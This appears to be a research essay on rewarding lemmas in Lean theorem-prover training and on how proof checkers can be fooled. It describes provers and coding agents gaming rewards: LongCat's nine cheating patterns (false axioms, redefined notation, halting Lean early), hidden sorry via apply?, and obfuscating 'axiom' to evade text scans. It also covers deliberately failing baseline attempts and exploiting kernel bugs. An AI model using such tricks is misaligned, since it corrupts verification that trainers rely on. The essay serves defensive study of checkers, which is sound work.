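Reuse across several proofs is a stricter test. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier study of LEGO-Prover to more models and to two systems that build libraries of Python functions for mathematical questions. LEGO-Prover again used many lemmas only once. With Llama 3.1, its successful proofs named 231 of the 721 lemmas it had retrieved, but only three of those names appeared in proofs of more than one problem. One lemma in the study, a formula for the product of 2^(2ᵏ) + 3^(2ᵏ) over all k below n,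 isn't trivial but seems unlikely to be needed for a second problem.

One of the Python systems, TroVE, had the opposite fault. It reused its functions often, but most of them were trivial. Of three functions that the researchers picked at random, the first divides one number by another, the second tests whether a number is a multiple of 12, and the third tests whether a number is a cube. The third is also wrong, because it checks whether x³ = x. On questions about tables, the function that Llama 3.1 reused most (2,326 times) adds up a column.

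A reward for reuse would therefore have been highest for adding up a column and almost zero for LEGO-Prover's lemmas. Frequent use doesn't show that a tool saved much work. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave a plain prompting method the same amount of computing as TroVE, it usually did as well or better. With Llama 3.1 on algebra problems, for example, it solved 40.1% and TroVE solved 36.3%. None of these systems trained a model on a reward, so these results are evidence about what reuse measures, not about how a model would exploit a reward for it.

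Machine-made libraries can still be useful. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and selecting useful theorems, which later searches can cite as lemmas. The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved human-written benchmark problems, and its discoveries also improved language models' proofs. Like DreamProver, which groups related lemmas, it selects what to keep, and this selection may explain why its library is useful.

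### The rise in the theorem's success rate

The most direct measure is how much more often the prover proves the theorem when given the lemma, which is Setlur and colleagues' definition of progress. I have found no experiment that rewards a Lean prover for lemmas in exactly this way, so what follows is my reasoning.

The measure handles the tricks above well. Supplying 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't raise the theorem's success rate. Supplying "if A, then G" raises it to nearly 100%, but the trainer rewards only proved lemmas, and a model that has proved this one has nearly proved the theorem. Splitting a lemma doesn't increase the reward if the trainer measures each piece with the earlier pieces already supplied, because the rises add up to the same total.

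Rewarding a lemma by how much it raises the prover's chance of proving the theorem can give equally hard lemmas very different rewards. Suppose a theorem needs two lemmas, and the prover proves each of them 1% of the time. Supplying one lemma raises the chance of proving the theorem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an increase of 0.0099. Supplying the other then raises it to nearly 1, an increase of 0.99, so the second lemma supplied gets 100 times the reward of the first. Basing the reward on the increase in the logarithm of the chance would treat them equally, but that requires accurate estimates of very small chances.

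A model can exploit noise in the measured success rates. Suppose a theorem has a 1% success rate and a lemma has no effect on it. If the trainer compares 32 attempts without the lemma to 32 with it, the second group will contain more successes about one time in five by chance. A trainer who rewards rises and ignores falls will therefore reward a model for proposing many useless lemmas. Subtracting the falls brings the average reward for such lemmas to zero. The trainer also needs a separate prover for these attempts, because a model that makes its own baseline attempts could increase its reward by deliberately failing them.

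### Empty specifications

Program verification has a close counterpart to the trivial lemma. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification states a condition that a program's output must meet, and the verifier checks that it does. The condition `ensures true` rules out no output, so every program meets it.

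Their reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the output contains readable Dafny code
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if the program passes verification
- up to 0.50 for the share of deliberately wrong outputs that the specification rules out

Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list would allow the wrong output 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

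Without a further rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, more than the 0.20 given to a serious specification that compiles but fails verification. Huang and colleagues therefore give a total reward of zero to empty specifications, including `requires false`, which no input can satisfy. They explain that a model might otherwise learn to prefer empty specifications and need many updates to rediscover informative ones.

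This is a precaution, and they do not report a run without it. A rule against particular phrases would also be easy to get around, since `ensures m == m` still earns 0.50 if the filter does not recognise it as trivial.

They did test removing other parts of the reward, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for ruling out wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs ruled out fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but the model passed verification less often than it had before reinforcement learning, because it had learned to write strict promises that the verifier could not confirm. Rewarding only one of the properties that make a statement useful can evidently weaken the other.

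### Whether provers farm trivial lemmas

Nobody seems to have reported a trained Lean prover that collects trivial lemmas for reward, but researchers have already guarded against it. Dong and colleagues use filters in Isabelle, Li and colleagues require a proof to cite every lemma, and the Guide gives trivial lemmas low marks. In Lean, researchers have instead seen a conjecturer game a reward for difficulty by making its statements needlessly complicated.

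The lack of reports is only weak evidence that trivial lemmas are harmless, because these projects removed the incentive before training began. One could test this directly by training the same prover twice with a bonus for every proved lemma, once with filters and once without, and comparing the lemmas the two versions write and the theorems they prove.

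## False proofs that the checking software accepts

The checking software can accept false lemmas, as well as ones that are true but trivial. How easily it accepts false ones depends on how the trainer tests for acceptance.

The easiest test is whether the file compiles, meaning that Lean processes it without reporting an error. A trainer needs to know more than this: that the kernel accepted a proof, that the proof is of this exact statement, and that it uses only permitted axioms. A file can compile without meeting these conditions, because a Lean file is a program. It can declare axioms, change notation, run its own code and tell Lean to stop reading. In almost all the cases below, the kernel itself made no mistake. (The next section covers kernel bugs.)

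### The `apply?` bug

The best-known case involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that proves the current goal. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic could fill a goal with a hidden `sorry` without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about such a gap when it adds the finished theorem to its records. But if the proof also contained a certain technical error, Lean stopped before that step, so it printed no error or warning and the kernel never checked the theorem.

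They found at least three such proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the prover of Ren and colleagues. One was on miniF2F, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote two more on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam university competition. One of these PutnamBench problems concerns an n-by-n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually perpendicular. The task is to show that if a block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model restated ab ≤ n in terms of cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and used `apply?` to prove the restatement, which amounts to the whole theorem.

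The model may not have known about the bug. In the miniF2F proof, the gap covers the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is true but which the model had tried and failed to prove. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, GasStationManager (2025) points out that training on an outcome reward still encourages a model to break the proof checker, and that nobody is notified when it succeeds.

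In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much false proofs can inflate a score. They tested three existing provers without further training, using plain sampling and a tree search that proposes subgoals. Their scoring software checked that each file compiled and searched it for `sorry`. They then listed the axioms behind each proof that passed and removed the proofs that still depended on the `sorry` axiom. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on 659 PutnamBench problems.

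| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of the five was a real gain. Tree search produced more false proofs and more real ones than plain sampling. With 128 attempts, the share of false proofs was 44% for plain sampling and 43% for tree search. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search, which is consistent with these figures.

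No such successes turned up for the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a Kimina prover, or for the DeepSeek prover on the three other benchmarks. The experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix, so an up-to-date installation should block this trick.

### A prover that learned to cheat during training

The DeepSeek cases involve finished models, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a prover that began to cheat during training. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning finds such weaknesses. The Chinese company Meituan trained the 560-billion-parameter model with a reward that required the file to compile and the target theorem to match the original. Around step 80, the share of training problems the model appeared to solve jumped.

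The team traced the jump to the parts of the file that the reward did not check. A model could add definitions, commands and notation around the theorem, which is useful for honest proofs but also allows many tricks. The team wrote a program that converts the Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured record of its parts, and compares that tree with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

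| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and matching theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both, plus the syntax-tree check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the old reward, about 71% of rewarded proofs failed the team's stricter test. Cheating also seems to have displaced real work, since the repaired model produced far more proofs that passed every check. Still, 29% of the repaired model's proofs that passed the first two checks failed the third. Some of these may be genuine proofs, because a strict rule about what a file may contain can also reject harmless additions.

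The team lists nine patterns of cheating:

1. Replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.
2. Telling Lean to stop reading before it reaches the theorem.
3. Declaring a false axiom and deriving the theorem from it.
4. Adding macros or other syntax that bypasses Lean's normal processing or suppresses errors.
5. Marking definitions as exempt from safety checks, which allows circular arguments.
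6. Adding a global variable that supplies a contradictory hypothesis.
7. Redefining a concept that the theorem mentions.
8. Changing what a symbol means in this one file.
9. Altering a definition that came with the problem.

Five of the nine (1, 6, 7, 8 and 9) change what the theorem says, and four of those can do so without changing its text. The team illustrates the eighth with a 2025 Putnam problem about a nonempty set S of positive integers. For every n in S, all positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ are also in S, and the task is to show that S contains every positive integer. The cheating file declares that every number divides every other. The hypothesis then immediately implies that S contains every positive integer. Because the theorem's text is unchanged, a program that compares only the text doesn't detect the cheat.

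### Trusting a compiled program

Legitimate proofs also use one of the risky features, the tactic `native_decide`. Lean can prove some claims by calculation, for example that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but this may be slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. The proof is then only as reliable as Lean's compiler and any fast replacement code that the compiled program uses.

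In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* how Lean can accept a false proof. The example uses a function that extracts part of a piece of text. According to its logical definition, the function should return nothing when asked for a one-byte slice at an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the entire text. One can therefore prove in Lean that the slice is both empty and not empty, and derive any theorem from the contradiction. In the company's demonstration, Lean's editor showed check marks beside a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

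The fault was outside the kernel, and a list of the proof's axioms shows an extra one for the compiled calculation. The fault affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method, so AI systems can evidently help find such faults when people ask them to.

Banning compiled evaluation would be the safest rule for a trainer, but it would also exclude legitimate uses. GasStationManager found `native_decide` in 11 of a Kimina prover's miniF2F solutions, and the one they examined used it to count the members of a small set. The Meituan team's example of a proof sketch uses it to compute the least common multiple of 8 and 3. A trainer could reward only proofs that avoid it and let the model learn slower methods. Since Lean 4.29.0, each compiled calculation has had its own axiom, so a trainer who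 allows the tactic can at least see which calculations a proof relies on.

### What each check rejects

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the checker. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution, whether or not the model intends to mislead, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts.

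Different checks can reject different failures. In the table, Lean's "environment" is its record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted so far, and a "reference statement" is one the trainer set in advance.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Added axiom | The proof relies on a falsehood that the file declared true | List of axioms |
| Hidden gap | The proof, or something it cites, contains a `sorry` | List of axioms |
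| Changed theorem | The file proves an easier statement under the same name | Comparison with a reference statement |
| Redefined notation | The theorem's text is the same but its symbols mean something else | Comparison that includes every definition the statement uses |
| Early termination | Lean stops before it reaches the theorem | Search for the theorem in Lean's output, not in the file's text |
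| Compiled evaluation | A compiled program gives a wrong answer | List of axioms |
| Interference with the environment | Code inserts a theorem without sending it to the kernel | A second run of the kernel over the stored proofs |

Searching the text for forbidden words is a poor substitute for these checks. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted benchmark proofs that compiled only because of such tricks. One submission built the word "axiom" from two fragments while Lean was running, so the word never appeared in the file. The false axiom was still in the list of axioms the theorem depended on.

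### From a list of axioms to Comparator

The easiest defence is to list the axioms a proof uses. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so a program can reject any proof that uses others. This check catches the false successes in Vamshi and Yang's audit but not a changed theorem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement uses the same three axioms. Rute (2025) warns against relying on Lean's command for listing axioms, since it is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

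GasStationManager's tool SafeVerify also compares the model's finished file with a target file from the trainer, which contains the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. SafeVerify rechecks the contents of both files with the kernel. It then checks that each theorem in the target has a counterpart in the model's file with the same name and statement, and that definitions already complete in the target are unchanged. It also checks that the proofs use only the three standard axioms, so it rejects any proof that uses compiled evaluation.

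SafeVerify reads Lean's compiled files, which an attacker can corrupt. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a malformed "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted. Within six hours, GasStationManager released a version of SafeVerify that rejects it. A person designed this attack, and no trained prover is known to have used anything like it.

AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom Math, gives up some of this protection for speed. It compares the theorem with a reference statement and rejects gaps, extra axioms and definitions marked unsafe. But it doesn't run the kernel a second time, so it can accept a false proof whose code inserts an unchecked theorem into the environment.

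Comparator, which the developers of Lean built, offers the strongest protection of the four. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation page, describes these steps:

1. The trainer writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Comparator compiles the model's file in a sandbox, an isolated process with limited access to the computer.
3. It exports the result to an inert file that contains the proof as data and cannot run code.
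4. It compares the theorem in this export with the one in the challenge file, including every definition that the statement uses.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on the trainer's list.
6. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the trainer wishes, through other kernels that different people wrote.

Hanson's malformed proof failed here because Comparator's export turned the corrupted number in it into an ordinary one.

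Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address the `apply?` bug, but this seems inconsistent with the documentation. If Lean drops a theorem, Comparator has no theorem to match against the challenge file, and if the theorem depends on `sorry`, the axiom check should reject it. Comparator still depends on the sandbox, on at least one correct kernel, and on the trainer having stated the right theorem.

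Xin and colleagues ran AXLE, SafeVerify and Comparator on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, four at a time on one machine. The last column gives the estimated time for the same machine to check 8,192 proofs, the number that Ren and colleagues sampled in each training round.

| Checker | Runs the kernel again | Checks an exported file | Median time per proof | Time for 8,192 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
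| AXLE | No | No | 0.97 s | 5 hours |
| SafeVerify | Yes | No | 10.1 s | 21 hours |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | 95.7 s | 88 hours |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator finished within ten minutes. Both tools rejected 880 of these, so only the 58 proofs they both accepted tested whether AXLE accepts proofs it should reject. Finding no failures in 58 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The requests also came from people who mostly wanted correct proofs. A model rewarded whenever AXLE accepts a proof might eventually find a weakness that those users had no reason to look for.

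In the 2025 discussion, Jason Rute proposed fast checks during training and strict ones for all final results, with occasional strict checks to find bugs in the fast checker. This protects published scores well but training less well, because a model may have learned a trick long before anyone runs the strict check.

GasStationManager suggested mixing false theorems into the training problems, since a "proof" of one would immediately show that the checker is broken. Rute replied that a language model may not attempt an obviously false theorem, and GasStationManager worried that discarding every model caught this way could favour models that avoid the false theorems. A sudden jump in the success rate, like the one at Meituan, is another useful warning sign, but a trick that spreads slowly might not cause a jump.

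### Paying for lemmas one at a time

With lemma credit, a trainer who checks a theorem and four lemmas in each attempt may need five times as many checks as one who checks only the theorem. Shorter proofs may not save much time, because Comparator and SafeVerify reload the library for every request. Comparator can check several theorems in one run, but its guarantee applies to the list as a whole, and lemma credit requires a separate verdict on each lemma.

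Lemma credit also gives the model more opportunities to cheat than an outcome reward does, because an outcome reward requires a trick to work on the theorem that the trainer chose. A trick that works on any one lemma earns partial credit, and the model may be able to choose a lemma that suits the trick.

If the checker accepts one false lemma as an axiom, every later lemma becomes provable. This risk arises in one of LongCat-Flash-Prover's search modes, which proves lemmas one by one and then cites them as axioms in later steps, leaving out their proofs to save memory. The checker must allow these axioms while rejecting any that the model made up. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by adding earlier subgoals to a lemma's hypotheses. The kernel then certifies only that the lemma follows from those subgoals, which is true even if one of them is false. With either method, someone has to assemble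 the whole proof and check it again before trusting the theorem.

Unproved lemmas cause a related problem, because Lean lets other proofs cite them. In a proof sketch, a model could "prove" one lemma by citing another that is still unproved, or two lemmas by citing each other. Listing the axioms that a proof depends on reveals this, but rejecting every proof that depends on an unproved lemma would also deny credit for a legitimate proof that uses an earlier one, unless the trainer first turns that earlier lemma into a hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which prevents later code from citing them. This works for lemmas that a trainer sets as separate tasks, but not for a sketch, where the main proof has to cite its lemmas.

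The hardest problem is that the prover writes the lemmas, so the trainer has no reference statements for them. A program can copy each lemma from the plan into a challenge file before the prover starts on the proofs, and Comparator can then confirm that the prover proved the lemma it proposed. But Comparator cannot check whether the lemma's symbols have their usual meaning. If the plan redefines divisibility, the copied lemma uses that definition too.

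Comparator's documentation warns about a similar case, in which the solver must supply part of the statement. A challenge might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, the intended answer being "true" or "false". A solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation says that such answers always need a further check, possibly by a person.

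The reconstruction check should reject most lemmas with altered meanings if Comparator confirms that the lemmas imply the trainer's reference statement of the theorem, with the usual definitions. A lemma about a redefined version of divisibility, for example, will usually not help to prove a theorem about the real one. A trainer can also forbid new definitions and notation in plans, though this excludes some legitimate plans. Neither measure stops the pair of lemmas from the previous section, an easy truth and an implication, because they use ordinary symbols and do imply the theorem.

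Rute's rule of strict checks for final results also covers less when lemmas earn credit, because on hard theorems most rewarded lemmas will come from failed attempts and never become part of a final result. A trainer would have to send a random sample of these lemmas to the strict checker as well. If 1% of the rewarded lemmas were false, a sample of 300 would contain at least one false lemma about 95% of the time. At the speed Xin and colleagues measured, Comparator would need a little over three hours on one machine to check the sample. The negations of proved lemmas can also serve as canaries, since the negation of a lemma with a valid proof is false. If the prover later "proves" the negation too, at least one of the two proofs exploits a fault in the checker.

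## Errors in the proof kernel

Strict checkers such as SafeVerify and Comparator ensure that the right theorem reaches the kernel with no extra axioms. They rely on the kernel to check the proof, so they cannot catch an invalid proof that the kernel accepts.

The worst case is a proof of `False`, a proposition in Lean that should have no proof. Anyone who has one can prove anything else in one step:

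```lean
theorem two_add_two (bug : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := bug.elim
```

Here `bug` is the proof of `False`, and any other statement could take the place of 2 + 2 = 5.

### Bad rules and bad programs

Lean's kernel could accept a proof of `False` either because the rules of Lean's logic allow one or because the rules are sound but the kernel fails to enforce them.

Even a proof checker with no bugs would accept false theorems if its logic were inconsistent. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, so any logic that lets one form it is inconsistent. Hales describes two repairs from the following decade. Zermelo's axioms for set theory don't allow sets like Russell's, and type theory makes them a syntax error. Lean uses a form of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

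For mathematicians used to set theory, Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner translated ordinary set theory into this calculus, and one version of the calculus back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory, where decades of study have turned up none. Any proof of consistency needs an assumption of this sort because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong cannot prove its own consistency.

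The kernel is an ordinary program, and no theorem about the logic rules out mistakes in its code. All the known bugs from the summer of 2026 were coding mistakes.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

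On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On July 28, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day, and its release notes (2026) warn that the bug worked even against Comparator.

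The bug concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that none of its components used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A user could supply a meaningless expression there and obtain a proof of `False`.

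The old version of nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel never inspected, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that extracts one component of an object, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and it includes the name of the object's type. The old nanoda did not verify that name, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the disproof had in that position.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

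De Moura concludes that this was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The diagnosis fits the facts, since the logic requires the missing check. But at the time no finished proof covered that part of the logic. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project, which aims to prove that a kernel correctly implements Lean's type theory, did not yet cover inductive types. Its kernel had the same bug because Carneiro had adapted that part from the official code. De Moura expects that trying to complete the proof would have exposed the bug.

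De Moura also rejects a proposal to restrict metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file run its own code while Lean processes it. The Collatz disproof needed this feature to send its malformed definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have rejected it. He argues that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

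### The bug hunt

Other kernel bugs were found that summer, both before and after the Collatz bug. Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed an earlier one on July 22, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (August 10, 2026) list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Such bugs can let a false proof through. Kumar's bug and one other also affected people who used Comparator without an external kernel such as nanoda.

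On August 21, Lean 4.33.1 (2026) blocked three more ways to prove `False`, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. De Moura published a second postmortem three days later, on the "kernel soundness bug hunt".

One of the three faults was in how the kernel stored equalities. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never equates expressions that differ, but it can miss some that are equal. For example, it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed in a way that linked a to c through b. Whether it accepted a = c therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made, and a specially built file could exploit this to derive `False`. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits, and nanoda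 rejected both.

Another fault made it possible to extract data from a proof. The kernel must prevent this because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Otherwise, one could extract "true" from one proof and "false" from another proof of the same proposition, and conclude that true equals false. To block such extraction, the kernel tests whether an expression is a proposition. For some malformed expressions, the test returned "no" when it should have reported an error, and the kernel then allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.

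Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, a page in a public collection of test proofs for kernels, describes a related proof of `False` that combines both faults. The official kernels of versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 accepted it.

The last of the three was in Lean's memory management. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. A file could push this count past its maximum, so that Lean freed an object still in use. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Nanoda does not run on Lean's runtime, so this bug did not affect it. The same release replaced an old version of the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in that library could in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results.

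The notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) stress that all three exploits need a deliberately constructed input. The exploits therefore matter mainly to people who check other people's proofs.

### Does a second checker help?

Lean's developers (2026) argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". Comparing kernels does not reveal a bug when they give the same result, as two did a few weeks later when both accepted a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

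Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks independent checkers have a poor record. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either. The towing stands for the memory that Lean needs to store complete proofs so that other programs can check them.

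De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case. The disproof had to exploit two distinct bugs to get past both kernels, and one of those bugs already had a fix. A user running the current version of nanoda would have caught the error.

The evidence since then is mixed but mostly favours a second checker. Nanoda caught all the additional mistakes that de Moura's first postmortem reports from the work with OpenAI, as well as both exploits of the stored equalities, but it missed the proof that leaked data. None of this strictly refutes Paulson, because people were already looking for kernel bugs when they found these, and nanoda did not alert anyone to a false proof that they had trusted. But the results show that the two kernels have largely different faults.

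These results may also make nanoda look more reliable than it is, because an exploit aimed at one kernel will often fail on another. The Collatz disproof, however, contained an exploit for each kernel. A trainer needs to know how hard it is to fool both at once, and the summer's bugs provide little evidence about that.

Paulson's deeper complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few basic axioms and construct inductive types and recursive functions from them, outside the kernel. This takes more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, and two of the five soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0 concerned nested inductive types, which supports his complaint. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose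 main concern is soundness. Lean's developers seem to agree in part, since they are now working on simpler kernels.

His case against storing proofs is weaker when the author is an AI system in training. Isabelle does not need stored proofs because only its kernel's functions can create a theorem. However, the checker then has to run the author's code. A separate program can check a stored proof, as Comparator does, without running anything the model wrote. De Moura counts this separation among the main advantages of Lean's approach.

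### Verified kernels

Another way to deal with bugs in the kernel is to prove that it has none. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduced two such kernels on October 15. One, con-leche, is written in Lean. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has none. Con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of `False`. This guarantee covers the whole class of programming mistakes behind the Collatz disproof.

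Like Werner's result, the guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so in principle a bug in that kernel could have let through a faulty proof about its replacement. This seems unlikely, because the known bugs need specially constructed input, and anyone can recheck the proof with nanoda. Somebody also has to read the theorem and confirm that it matches what the developers intended.

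The most practical risk is that the theorem covers con-leche's source code, not the compiled program that runs. A fault in Lean's compiler, memory management or arithmetic library could still let a false proof through, and the August fixes corrected faults in the last two. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, creating the second kernel, con-ron. He then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. For a compiler or runtime fault to let a false proof past both kernels, two separate sets of software would have to fail on the same proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

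Although con-leche is verified, it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since Lean 4.35.0, a single command can recheck a project with the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command also runs a copy of the official kernel designed to stop when it detects memory corruption, which could make the ordinary kernel silently give a wrong answer.

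Much larger projects are harder to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib, and de Moura says the current method for external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. An individual may be unable to run even the ordinary check. In Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof says his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

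A trainer instead has to check a huge number of small proofs. If every check included all of Mathlib and took 100 seconds, checking 8,192 proofs would take more than nine days. A single proof usually depends on only part of the library, but trainers would still benefit from external kernels that can check a new lemma without repeating earlier work. De Moura lists this as something Lean still needs.

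### Kernel bugs in training

The *Xena* post argues that a Lean check is still useful despite soundness bugs, and for most purposes that is right. A mathematician writing an honest proof is very unlikely to construct a malformed nested type by accident. Soundness bugs matter more in training, which involves far more attempts and reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

Suppose one attempt in 10 million triggers a kernel bug. Someone who writes 1,000 proofs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it. A training run of 1,000 rounds with 8,192 proofs each makes about 8.2 million attempts, which gives a 56% chance that at least one triggers the bug. If one does and the other attempts in its group fail, GRPO reinforces the false proof as strongly as it would a valid one.

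With two kernels that fail independently at that rate, the chance over the whole run falls to about 1 in 12 million. But the trainer has to require both from the start, so that a proof exploiting a bug in only one kernel gets no reward and training doesn't reinforce the exploit. If the trainer adds the second kernel later, the model may already have learned to exploit the first and needs only one more bug. Kernels also aren't fully independent. Carneiro's kernel inherited the Collatz bug from code he adapted, and Lean's kernel and nanoda both let data leak from a proof.

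The figure of 1 in 10 million is made up, and the true rate may be far lower for a prover that writes only ordinary tactics. The known exploits all needed unusual input, which a trainer can exclude by limiting what a file may contain. De Moura is right that Lean's soundness should not depend on such limits, but they can still serve as an additional barrier.

Lemma credit makes a kernel bug more valuable to the model. Once the model has learned to prove `False` using the bug, it can paste the same few lines into every lemma and earn the full reward for each. A sudden jump in the success rate would probably reveal this, but a model that used the trick only on lemmas it could not otherwise prove would be harder to notice.

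Trainers can partly repair the damage if they keep the proofs they rewarded. When someone reports a kernel bug, they can recheck those proofs with the corrected kernel to see whether the model exploited it. If it did, they would have to return to an earlier version of the model, as the Meituan team did when its prover began to cheat.

There is no published evidence yet that rewarding accepted proofs has led a prover to discover a kernel bug during training. Lean's developers attribute the three August exploits to deliberate adversarial testing, and Hulin and Kumar used AI assistance outside any reported training run. These cases show only that AI systems can find such bugs when people direct them to.

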